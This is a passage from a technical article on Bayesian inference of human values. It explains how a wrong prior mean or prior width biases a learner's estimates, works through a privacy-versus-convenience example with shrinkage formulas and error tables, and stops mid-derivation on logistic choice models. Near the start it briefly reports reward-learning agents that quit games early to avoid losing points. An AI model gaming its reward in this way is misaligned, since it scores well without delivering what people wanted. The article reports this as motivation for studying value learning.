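# Prior mean and prior width in Bayesian inference of human values

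## Inferring human values from noisy evidence

Bayesian inference of human values lets a computer system estimate what a person cares about from what the person says and does. The system starts with a provisional belief about the person's values, called the prior, and shifts it towards the values that best explain the evidence. The centre of the prior, the prior mean, is the system's best guess before any evidence arrives. Its spread, the prior width, measures how uncertain that guess is. An error in the mean has different consequences from an error in the width.

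Interest in the method comes largely from the difficulty of specifying goals for artificial intelligence. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score, the reward, and somebody has to write the function that computes it. This is easy for a board game but hard for housework. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well without giving people what they wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists cases where this has happened, including agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

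The alternative is reward learning, in which the system infers the reward function from human behaviour or feedback. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* argues for this approach on the grounds that even small errors in a hand-written specification can lead to bad results, whereas machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis among a vast number, given suitable data. A commenter objected that data do not remove the problem, because someone must still specify how to infer a person's goals from their behaviour, and can get that wrong too. The essay's author agreed. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats even a hand-written reward as evidence about what its writer intended.

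### What counts as evidence

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) define the common kinds of feedback in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. In a rating, a person scores a piece of behaviour, from 1 to 10 in their experiments. In a comparison, the person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour or declares a tie. A demonstration is an example of the behaviour the person wants. A correction is an improved version of something the system has just done, as when someone pushes a robot's arm to where it should have gone. Comparisons are popular because they are quick to make. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and the contractors typically answered within three to five seconds.

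People also give evidence without meaning to. Jeon and colleagues treat hitting a robot's off switch as a choice of a stopped robot over whatever the robot was about to do. A neat row of shoes by the front door is also evidence, because somebody took the trouble to arrange them. The general method treats each such act as a choice from a set of options, made approximately in line with the person's values. The options are known when the system offers a choice of two clips, but with a demonstration the system has to assume what else the person could have done, and a wrong assumption can spoil the inference.

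None of this evidence is exact. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, even when one clip is clearly better. Metz and colleagues added bell-shaped random error to their simulated ratings. Such random error, called noise, makes some ratings too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancel over many ratings. Systematic error doesn't cancel because it pushes every observation in the same direction.

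### Prior, human model and posterior

To learn about a person's values from a rating or a choice, the system needs a human model, which is an assumption about how likely someone with particular values is to give a particular answer. Statisticians call this the likelihood. Bayes' rule combines it with the prior to produce the posterior, the system's belief after seeing the evidence.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. Which explanation is more likely depends heavily on the prior, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a person who likes anchovies takes that can half the time, and a person who hates them takes it by mistake 2% of the time. Those two figures are the human model. If the prior probability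 that Ben likes anchovies is 10%, "likes them" scores 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.050 and "took them by mistake" scores 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018, so the posterior probability that he likes them is 0.050 out of 0.068, or 74%. If the prior probability is 1%, the posterior is 20%, and a mistake becomes the better explanation of the same action.

Write θ for the value parameter, the unknown number (or list of numbers) that says how much the person values something, and D for the data. Bayes' rule is then

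p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

Here p(θ) is the prior, p(D | θ) is the human model and p(θ | D) is the posterior. The term p(D) only rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one.

A prior matters most where there is no evidence. De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. A system that observes only behaviour has to infer this preference from prior assumptions about people, for instance that they value their health.

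### Two research traditions, one inference

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of reward learning that uses demonstrations. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998 as working out which reward function an agent is optimising, given its behaviour, its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) provided methods for solving it, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) added an explicit prior and posterior. Reinforcement learning from human feedback instead uses people's judgements of behaviour, most often comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to two independent papers from 2011. Christiano and colleagues scaled it to deep neural networks in 2017, with people judging less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

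The two traditions use the same mathematics. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out that a demonstrated answer and a preference label are both human choices. For either one, a researcher can write down the probability of the observed choice under a given reward function, then search for the reward function that makes the whole set of observed choices most probable.

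That search, maximum likelihood estimation, yields a single best-fitting reward function and uses no explicit prior. Researchers often prefer it because a full posterior over reward functions is hard to compute for large problems. But a method can imply a prior that nobody chose. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, when the expert's behaviour is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's original algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a prior with a sharp peak at zero. Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights in their reward network, which has the same effect as giving those weights a bell-shaped prior centred on zero.

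### An example: privacy against convenience

In this example, an assistant chooses software settings for one person, and θ is the extra weight this person gives privacy over convenience. If θ is 0, the person is indifferent between the two, and if it is positive, they favour privacy. The true value is 2, but the assistant does not know this and starts with a prior mean of 0. Zero is a natural starting point. Ramachandran and Amir suggest priors centred at zero for the many real problems in which most situations have almost no reward, positive or negative.

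Two versions of the learner differ only in prior width. Both have normal priors, one narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one wide, with a standard deviation of 3. The person then gives ten ratings, each equal to the true value of θ plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. With that much noise, about one rating in six falls below zero, as if the person preferred convenience.

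| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| True extra weight on privacy | θ | 2 |
| Prior mean | m | 0 |
| Prior bias | b = m − θ | −2 |
| Prior width, narrow prior | τ | 0.5 |
| Prior width, wide prior | τ | 3 |
| Noise in one rating | σ | 2 |
| Number of ratings | n | 10 |

### Three ways to be wrong

An assumption is misspecified when it differs from the process it is meant to describe. In value learning, the term covers three easily confused errors: a wrong prior mean, a wrong prior width and a wrong human model.

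A wrong prior mean is the simplest of them. The centre of the belief is in the wrong place, here by 2.

A wrong prior width is harder to define than a wrong prior mean. In *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025) call a prior correct when it matches the distribution that generated the parameter. This definition works well for a service with many users. Users differ in how much they care about privacy, so the prior mean and width can match the true average and spread across users. A single person with one fixed value has no spread to match, and Liu and colleagues note that any prior with nonzero width is then strictly misspecified.

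For a single person, a more useful and looser standard is whether the width allows for an error as large as the one the learner has actually made. The narrow prior fails this standard badly. The truth lies four standard deviations from its centre, and the learner gives an error at least that large a chance of about 1 in 16,000. Under the wide prior, the truth is two thirds of a standard deviation from the centre, and the learner gives an error at least that large roughly even odds. Both priors are misplaced, but only the narrow one is overconfident. A prior can also be too wide. If the true value were 0.1, a prior width of 3 would make the learner far less sure than it had reason to be.

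A wrong human model, unlike a misspecified prior, is a mistake about the link between values and behaviour. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a learner with a misspecified prior as having the wrong distribution for θ but the right distribution for the data given θ. With a wrong human model, the distribution for the data given θ is wrong. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a person picks the product in flashy packaging because they had no way to judge the cheaper one on its merits, and a robot that overlooks this concludes that the person values flashy packaging. In the privacy example, suppose the person rates each setting just after enjoying its convenience, and every rating comes out one point low. A learner that expects the ratings to centre on θ then has a wrong human model, even if its prior is good.

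In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), the accuracy of the inference depended far more on whether the learner assumed the right kind of human behaviour than on which irrationality the simulated person had. One simulated person was short-sighted and walked to a nearby reward without noticing a better one further away. A learner that assumes foresight infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the better one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that in the worst case a tiny error in the human model can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also found a condition under which the squared error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Roughly, the condition is that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone more likely to choose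 vanilla. Many natural human biases met this condition in their experiments, but they also give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

The three errors are easy to confuse because they can produce the same result. A learner that underestimates someone's concern for privacy may have started too low, held its first guess too firmly, or trusted ratings that were too low. The assumed size of the noise is also part of the human model, and a learner that takes σ to be 6 when it is 2 will discount the ratings much as a learner with too narrow a prior would. Liu and colleagues point out that, in practice, an analyst can test a data model by checking how well it fits the data, but seldom has a reliable way to test a prior.

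In the privacy example as it stands, the human model is correct, since the ratings do centre on θ and the learner knows how noisy they are. Only the prior is wrong. With unlimited time that might hardly matter. In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) observe that over a very long run a prior need only contain a "grain of truth", some small probability on the right answer, and both the narrow and the wide prior do. But their example is a news site that can recommend only a few articles before a new reader leaves, and the assistant here gets only ten ratings. It therefore matters how far ten ratings move each learner from 0 towards 2, and how much worse the wide prior does when the first guess was nearly right.

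## How the prior and the data are weighed

When the true value is 2, ten ratings move the narrow learner from 0 to 0.77 on average and the wide learner from 0 to 1.91. Both figures come from a formula that is exact when the prior and the noise are normal (Gaussian). By the same formula, if the true value were 0, as both learners first guessed, the narrow learner's estimate would be closer to it on average.

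### A weighted average

A normal prior has a density proportional to exp(−(θ − m)²/2τ²). If the person gives n ratings with average ȳ, then under the human model the probability of those ratings, as a function of θ, is proportional to exp(−n(ȳ − θ)²/2σ²). The individual ratings enter this expression only through their average because their scatter around it does not depend on θ.

Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, which adds their exponents. Each exponent is a quadratic in θ, so the sum is a quadratic too, and the posterior is again normal. Completing the square gives its mean and variance:

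posterior mean = (m/τ² + n·ȳ/σ²) / (1/τ² + n/σ²)

posterior variance = 1 / (1/τ² + n/σ²)

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the sample average, as Solea, in *Bayesian Statistical Methods*, points out. The weights are precisions, a precision being one divided by a variance. A narrow prior has a high precision, and each new rating adds 1/σ² to the precision of the data. Multiplying through by σ² and writing k for σ²/τ² makes the formulas easier to read:

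posterior mean = (k·m + n·ȳ) / (k + n)

posterior variance = σ² / (k + n)

The ratio k is the prior strength. *Being an informed Bayesian* (Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae, 2014) treats it as a sample size, so the prior counts for as much as k ratings that average m. In the privacy example, the narrow prior has a strength of 4/0.25 = 16 ratings and the wide prior 4/9 = 0.44 ratings. The first real rating therefore moves the estimate 1/17 of the way (about 6%) towards that rating under the narrow prior, and 69% of the way under the wide prior.

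The posterior variance does not depend on the average rating or the prior mean. If the ten ratings averaged 20 instead of 2, the narrow learner would report the same uncertainty, even though 20 is forty prior widths from its prior mean. Reimherr and colleagues note that in this setting one cannot detect a conflict between the prior and the data from the variance alone.

The distance a normal prior pulls an estimate grows in proportion to how far the observed value lies from the prior mean, with no upper limit. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) show this in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, a paper on estimating the effects of product changes from online experiments. Ten ratings averaging 20 would leave the learner with the narrow prior at an estimate of 7.7. A prior with heavier tails can pull the estimate less when the evidence is this extreme.

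### What ten ratings do

Over many repetitions, the mean rating ȳ averages out to θ, so the expected posterior mean is θ + b·k/(k + n). The initial error b is therefore multiplied by k/(k + n), which shrinks it from −2 to −1.23 for the narrow learner and to −0.09 for the wide learner.

The factor equals one half when n = k, so the prior strength k is also the number of ratings needed to halve the initial error. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 9k ratings, which is 144 for the narrow learner and 4 for the wide one.

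Bias is only part of the error, since any particular set of ten ratings also carries noise. Wilensky (2025), in *Anomalous Mean Scatter Memo*, derives the expected squared distance between the posterior mean and the truth as a sum of two terms. If the learner knows the noise level, they are

mean squared error = n·σ²/(k + n)² + b²·k²/(k + n)²

The first term comes from noise in the ratings and the second from the error in the prior mean. The table compares the two learners with the plain average of the ratings, which uses no prior.

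| After ten ratings, true value 2 | Narrow prior | Wide prior | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior strength k | 16 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Share of the weight on the prior | 62% | 4% | 0% |
| Expected estimate | 0.77 | 1.91 | 2 |
| Posterior width (standard error for the average) | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Error from noise | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Error from the prior mean | 1.51 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 1.57 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
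| 95% intervals that contain the truth | 3% | 95% | 95% |

Almost all of the narrow learner's error comes from the prior. The standard deviation of its estimate is only 0.24, so a fresh set of ten ratings would again give an estimate close to 0.77. A developer who checked the assistant by rerunning it on new ratings from the same person would see consistent answers and might well assume they were accurate.

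The last row of the table measures overconfidence. A 95% interval extends 1.96 posterior widths either side of the posterior mean, which is 0.77 each way for the narrow learner. This interval includes 2 only if the posterior mean is at least 1.23. That is 1.9 standard deviations above its average and happens about 3% of the time.

*Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) gives the general formula for the chance that an interval misses the true value. That chance depends only on the bias and the interval's half-width, both measured in standard deviations of the estimate. For the narrow learner, the bias is 5.1 and the half-width is 3.2, so the interval nearly always falls short of the true value.

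*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) found a milder version of the effect in simulations where observers learned from choices. In each of 945 pairs, an artificial chooser picked between two ways of dividing payoffs with someone else over 24 rounds, and an artificial observer tried to infer how much the chooser cared about the other's payoff. Observers with wider priors needed fewer rounds to get halfway from their first guess to the truth. With the most erratic choosers, the final correlation between true and inferred altruism rose from 0.80 for the narrowest priors to 0.84 for the widest. With the most consistent choosers, it was 0.93 for narrow priors, 0.95 for medium ones and 0.94 for the widest, so there was little to gain from widening the prior beyond medium.

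Those differences are small, but correlation can miss large errors. If an observer estimated everyone's altruism at half its true level, the estimates would still correlate perfectly with the truth. The narrow learner in the privacy example makes this kind of error.

### When the first guess is right

If the person is instead indifferent between privacy and convenience, θ is 0 and the first guess is correct. After ten ratings, the narrow learner's mean squared error is 0.06 and the wide learner's is 0.37, about six times as much. All of the wide learner's error comes from noise in the ratings, and a narrower prior would have reduced it.

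The difference is clearer after one rating. An indifferent person gives a rating of 2 or more about one time in six by chance. A first rating of exactly 2 would move the wide learner's estimate to 1.38 and the narrow learner's to 0.12.

Reimherr and colleagues express such gains and losses in observations. They add the posterior variance to the squared error, then calculate how many extra observations a learner without prior information would need to do equally well. By this measure, a prior centred exactly on the truth has between one and a half and two times its nominal strength. With ten ratings, the narrow prior is equivalent to about 28 extra ratings instead of its nominal 16. The figure is higher because the average of 16 real ratings would not exactly match the true value, as this prior mean does.

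A bad enough prior has the same effect as losing data. When the true value is 2, the narrow prior is equivalent to losing about 5.4 of the learner's ten ratings, while the wide prior is equivalent to gaining about 0.6 of a rating. In one of Reimherr and colleagues' simulations, the prior mean was four prior widths from the truth, the same relative error as the narrow learner's, and the effect was equivalent to losing about 9 of 20 observations.

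*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) reports a reward-learning experiment in which an accurate prior helped and a mistaken one hurt. The learner inferred the weights of a reward function from people's preferences, given that the original reward had left some features underspecified. With a prior based on that information, it recovered the true reward faster than the baselines in both test environments. But wrongly classing a feature as underspecified set its prior mean to zero when its true weight was not. The learner then did worse until it had enough preference data to overcome the error.

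The argument for a narrow prior is stronger for a service with many users than a single case suggests. If users' values follow the narrow prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the narrow learner's mean squared error after ten ratings averages 0.15 across users, against 0.40 for the plain average, and its 95% intervals contain the truth for 95% of users. A user with a true value of 2 is extremely rare in that population but still gets a mean squared error of 1.57. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who shrink estimates in this way put the accuracy of the group ahead of the protection of individuals. In value learning, the larger errors fall on people with unusual values.

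Even the group's intervals depend on the distribution's shape as well as its centre and spread. Armstrong and colleagues show that intervals meant to cover 95% of true values can cover as few as 74% when those values have the assumed variance but are not normally distributed.

### When a prior helps, and how wide to make it

The plain average of n ratings has a mean squared error of σ²/n. The posterior mean beats it when

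(n·σ² + b²·k²) / (k + n)² < σ²/n

Multiplying out both sides, cancelling the term they share and dividing by n·k² leaves b² < 2σ²/k + σ²/n. Since σ²/k is just τ², the condition becomes

b² < 2τ² + σ²/n

With ten ratings, the narrow prior therefore helps if the first guess is within 0.95 of the truth, and the wide prior helps if it is within 4.29. In the example, the wide prior's first guess is off by 2, so it does slightly better than no prior.

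If the prior mean is off by less than about 1.4 prior widths (b² < 2τ²), using the prior gives a better estimate than the plain average, however many ratings there are. If the error is larger, the prior helps only when there are few ratings. The narrow prior's mean is off by four widths. With one rating, using this prior gives a mean squared error of 3.56, compared with 4 for the plain average. With two ratings, the figures are 3.19 and 2, and the plain average remains better as more ratings arrive.

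Statisticians also reached this result without Bayesian inference. Ridge regression fits a model while penalising large coefficients, which again amounts to a normal prior, as *High heritability does not imply accurate prediction* (2020) notes. Hoerl and Kennard proved in 1970 that some positive penalty always gives a smaller mean squared error than none. The reason, according to *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), is that the estimate without a penalty has no bias but may have a large variance, and the penalty adds some bias to reduce the variance.

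*Finite-Sample Risk Approximation and Risk-Consistent Tuning for Generalized Ridge Estimation* (Iwasawa, 2025) extends the result to a broad class of nonlinear models, where it holds approximately. A weak enough pull towards a chosen target improves the estimate even when the target is wrong. Iwasawa gives an explicit limit on the strength of the pull, which reduces to the inequality above in the Gaussian case.

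However, no single strength of pull toward the prior mean is guaranteed to help for every possible truth, because how weak the pull must be depends on how wrong the prior mean is.

Bias is not proof of a mistake. According to *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (2025), a Bayes estimator is necessarily biased whenever there is statistical error, even if its assumed distribution is correct. In the population that matches the narrow prior, the learner underestimates everyone above 0 and overestimates everyone below 0, but it is still more accurate on average than the unbiased alternative.

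A second rule gives the best width for a prior mean with a known error. Treat the mean squared error as a function of k and look for the point where its slope is zero. The condition is k·b² = σ², or

τ = |b|

The best prior width equals the size of the error in the first guess, however many ratings the person gives. The table shows the mean squared error after ten ratings for several widths and three sizes of initial error.

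| Prior width τ | Prior strength k | First guess right | Off by 1 | Off by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| No prior | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The rule works because an average of k real ratings has a typical error of σ/√k, which equals τ. A first guess that is wrong by exactly τ is as accurate as k real ratings would normally be, so it should get the weight of k ratings. Under the measure that Reimherr and colleagues use, a prior whose bias equals its width is also worth exactly its nominal strength. At that width the mean squared error equals the posterior variance, so the learner's stated uncertainty matches its real error.

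A learner that knew the size of its own error could almost correct it, so the rule is more useful for a group of people. The mean squared error depends on b only through b², so the best single width for the group is the root mean square of the initial errors. Suppose users differ with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the developers placed the prior mean 1 away from the users' true average. The best width is then √(0.5² + 1²), or about 1.12. A developer who is unsure where to put the prior mean should therefore make the prior wider than the real spread of users.

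Making the prior too narrow can increase the error far more than making it too wide. When the first guess is off by 2, dropping the prior altogether raises the error from 0.36 to 0.40, whereas making the prior four times too narrow raises it to 1.57. With ten ratings, having no prior can add at most 0.40 to the error. The error added by a prior that is too narrow has no upper limit, because it grows with the square of the first guess's error. Still, a prior of width 0.5 gives a smaller error than one of width 3 whenever the first guess is within 0.90 of the truth, so a developer with good evidence about users loses some accuracy by choosing the wider prior.

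When θ is a list of numbers, the prior's influence on each one depends on how much data there is about it. A prior can hardly matter for the values a person often expresses and still largely determine the estimates of the rest. Suppose the assistant has ten ratings about privacy and one about how often the person wants notifications, and it starts with the narrow prior on both and treats them as unrelated. It will close 38% of the gap on privacy and 6% on notifications. *Linear Model and Extensions* gives a formula for ridge regression that has the same consequence, because the penalty shrinks an estimate most in the directions where the data are least informative.

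### Misjudging the noise

The formulas so far assume that the learner knows σ. Wilensky's derivation separates the assumed noise from the true noise, which makes the effect of a wrong assumption easy to trace. A learner that assumes s when the true value is σ computes its prior strength as k = s²/τ². A correctly informed learner would get the same strength from a prior of width τ·σ/s, so overestimating the noise threefold has the same effect on the estimate as making the prior one third as wide.

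If the wide learner assumes that the noise level σ is 6 when it is 2, its prior strength rises from 0.44 to 4, and its expected estimate after ten ratings drops from 1.91 to 1.43. A learner with a prior width of 1 and the correct noise level would have the same expected estimate.

The two learners are equally slow to learn but differ in the uncertainty they report. The one with the narrower prior reports a posterior width of 0.53 and is overconfident, since its 95% intervals contain the true value only about 85% of the time. The one that overestimates the noise reports a width of 1.60, and its intervals almost always contain the true value. This difference can help identify why a system responds slowly to feedback, provided the system reports its uncertainty.

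Underestimating the noise, like widening the prior, makes the estimate follow the ratings more closely, including their chance errors. It also makes the reported width smaller than the data justify.

### Why the prior fades

With enough ratings, learners with narrow and wide priors converge on nearly the same posterior. The logarithm of the posterior is the logarithm of the prior plus one term for each rating, so the prior's contribution stays fixed while the ratings' contribution grows with their number, n. The ratings also confine the plausible values to a window roughly σ/√n wide. When n is large, any smooth prior is nearly flat across this window and has little effect on which values within it are favoured.

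The Bernstein–von Mises theorem generalises this argument beyond normal priors and normal noise. Under its conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution whose centre and width depend on the data and the human model but not on the prior. In the privacy example, the centre is the average rating and the width is σ/√n. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, sets out the conditions, which in plain words are these:

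- The human model is right, so some value of θ really does generate the data in the way the learner assumes.
- Only one value of θ fits best. If two values led to the same ratings, no quantity of ratings could separate them.
- The best value lies inside the permitted range and not at its edge.
- The data carry some information about θ, and a finite amount of it.
- The probability of the data changes smoothly as θ changes.
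- The prior density is continuous around the true value.

The prior density must also be above zero at the true value. If the model of the human is inaccurate, the posterior can narrow just as much around the wrong value.

*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) proves versions of the theorem without the smoothness condition. They require instead that the logarithms of the prior and of the likelihood, plotted against θ, never curve upwards. Normal distributions meet this requirement, and so does noise whose distribution comes to a sharp point in the middle, which fails the usual smoothness condition.

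The theorem concerns the limit of unlimited data. For a fixed number of ratings, *Distances between nested densities* (Ley, Reinert and Swan, 2015) bounds how far a prior moves the whole posterior from where the data alone would have put it. The paper measures the move by the average distance probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other. With a normal prior, that distance is at least k/(k + n) times the gap between the average rating and the prior mean. If ten ratings average 2, the narrow prior moves the posterior by 1.23 to 1.73, and the wide prior moves it by 0.09 to 0.11. Both distances go to zero as ratings accumulate.

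*Semiparametric posterior limits* (2013) suggests, based on a simulation, that the limit becomes a good approximation after several hundred to several thousand observations. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), a wrong prior can significantly raise the number needed, even when the model of the data is correct.

The narrow learner's bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n once n is well above k, while the noise in its estimate shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. But the bias starts out so much larger that it exceeds the noise until the 256th rating, which takes more than eight months at one rating a day. The learner also remains overconfident. Its 95% intervals contain the true value 3% of the time after 10 ratings, about 50% after 50, 70% after 100 and 92% after 1,000.

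### Values with zero prior probability

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a value with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the data are. Suppose a developer decides that nobody could give privacy an extra weight of more than 1, and cuts off the wide prior above 1. The learner then cannot infer the true value of 2, however much data it receives.

The learner's estimate moves away from its starting point as ratings accumulate. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) show in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* that when the truth lies outside the range a prior allows, the posterior concentrates around the allowed point whose predictions are closest to the real distribution of the data. Here that point is 1. After ten ratings averaging 2, the posterior mean is 0.73 and the posterior width is 0.24. After a hundred such ratings, the mean is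 0.96 and the width is 0.04.

The cut-off makes the wide learner too certain of a wrong answer. Without it, the learner's posterior would have a width of 0.20 after a hundred ratings, five times its width with the cut-off. Because the true value lies beyond the cut-off, the ratings keep pushing the posterior against it, and the width shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. *The Bernstein-von Mises theorem and nonregular models* (2012) shows that posteriors that pile up at a boundary narrow at this faster rate and take a lopsided Gamma shape instead of the normal bell.

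Data can overcome a tiny prior probability but not a prior probability of zero. Suppose a learner considers only two values, 1 and 2, and gives the true value, 2, a prior probability of one in a million. Each rating multiplies the odds in favour of 2 by about 1.13 on average (strictly, it adds an average of 1/8 to their natural logarithm). After about 110 ratings the two values are equally probable, and soon afterwards the learner is nearly certain of 2. If the prior probability of 2 were zero, the odds would stay at zero after any number of ratings.

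Under Cromwell's rule, a developer should assign prior probabilities of 0 and 1 only to matters of logic. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who pleaded with the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

Following the rule as written is easy but may achieve little. A normal prior of any width gives every value some density, so even one with a width of 0.01 complies. But that prior carries as much weight as 40,000 ratings, and cutting the initial error to a tenth would take 360,000 ratings, which is more questions about software settings than anyone will answer.

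Choices that look merely technical often impose hard limits on the prior. Stanley and colleagues' model of how people infer each other's motives restricts the weight a person places on someone else's payoff to between −1 and 1. This range is convenient for computation, but the model cannot represent anyone whose weight lies outside it. Leaving a feature out of the reward function is more drastic, since it amounts to a prior that fixes the feature's weight at exactly zero. Stanley and colleagues warn that if the model has no separate term for altruism, the person's concern for others will show up as a dislike of inequality.

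## Learning from choices instead of ratings

The assistant in the privacy example learns roughly how much a person cares about privacy when the person gives a rating. If the person instead picks one of two settings, the assistant learns only which one they prefer. A choice therefore usually carries less information than a rating, and how much less depends on the person's values.

A prior that was far too wide did little harm with ratings, but with choices it can do more harm than one that is far too narrow.

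### The logistic choice model

Suppose the assistant offers two settings, A and B, where A gives more privacy and B more convenience. The usual human model for the person's choice is

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ))

An indifferent person, with θ = 0, picks A half the time. The rationality coefficient β sets how steeply the probability of picking A rises with θ. With β = 1, a person whose θ is 2 picks A 88% of the time, and one whose θ is 5 picks it 99.3% of the time. The calculations below assume that β is 1 and that the learner knows this, since a learner with the wrong β can stay wrong however many choices it observes.

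This formula is called the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). It gives each option a utility, and the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their utilities, which here is θ. Reward models for language models use the same formula, with a learned function computing the utility of each response.

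One way to derive the curve is to assume that the person forms a noisy impression of each option's utility and picks the option with the higher impression. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, the choice probabilities are exactly those above. On this account, the person has something like a noisy rating of the difference in utility between the two options but reports only whether it is positive or negative.

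### From choices to demonstrations

With more than two options, the probability of choosing option i is proportional to exp(β × rewardᵢ). The same rule can describe demonstrations if the options are all the ways the person could have behaved. Researchers call a demonstrator who follows this rule Boltzmann-rational because the formula matches the Boltzmann distribution in physics.

Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning applies the Boltzmann rule to one action at a time. The probability that the person takes a given action is proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the total future reward if the person takes that action and then behaves optimally. The posterior over reward functions is proportional to the prior times the product of these probabilities over all observed actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning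 to Misspecification*, list Boltzmann rationality among the three most common models of demonstrators, but point out that human behaviour is much more complex than any of them.

A learner can use both demonstrations and choices, with the posterior from the demonstrations serving as the prior for the choices. *Asking Smarter Questions* describes how errors in the demonstrations carry over into that prior. A person who teaches a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee may keep it well away from the laptop but pay little attention to how close it passes to people. The demonstrations then give a misleading weight for distance to people. The robot starts asking for comparisons with a prior that is wrong about that feature, and its early questions go towards correcting the error.

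### How much one choice reveals

Let y be 1 if the person picks A and 0 if they pick B, and let p be the probability of A. The logarithm of the probability of the observed choice is

y·ln p + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p)

As θ changes, p changes at the rate βp(1 − p), so the slope of this expression works out to β(y − p). Differentiating again gives −β²p(1 − p), whichever option the person picked. The size of this curvature is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply one observation pins down θ:

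information in one choice = β²p(1 − p)

A rating with noise standard deviation σ has information 1/σ². A choice therefore gives about as much information as a rating with noise variance 1/(β²p(1 − p)). The ratings in the privacy example have a noise variance of 4, so one choice by an indifferent person gives as much information as one rating.

| True value θ | Chance of choosing privacy | Information in one choice | Equivalent noise variance | Choices worth one rating |
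|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 9.5 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 22 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 150 | 38 |

A choice loses information because it reports only the sign of the person's noisy impression. If the person could report the impression itself, the report would be as informative as a rating with a noise variance of 3, whatever the value of θ. The sign keeps three quarters of that information when the person is torn (θ = 0), but only about 2% when θ is 5, because the learner could have predicted the choice.

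*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) describes the same problem in inferring a program's beliefs from its actions. The program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs, which is known as a bandit problem. Once it has settled on one option, its behaviour reveals little about how much better it believes that option to be, because many different gaps in believed payoff lead to practically the same choices. The paper therefore measures gaps only in rounds where the program is still reasonably likely to choose different options.

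A learner can keep choices informative by offering closer trade-offs, such as by making a private setting less convenient. It may also need to learn only the order of the options, which is easier than learning the distances between them. In simulations with moderate noise, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) found that replacing 30% of the comparisons with random answers had little effect on the final ranking (*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*).

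### A limit on how far choices can correct a prior

The logistic model also limits how far each choice can move the estimate. The posterior has its peak where the slope of its logarithm is zero. The normal prior contributes −(θ − m)/τ² to that slope, and each choice contributes β(y − p). Setting the total to zero gives

θ̂ − m = βτ² × Σ(yᵢ − p̂)

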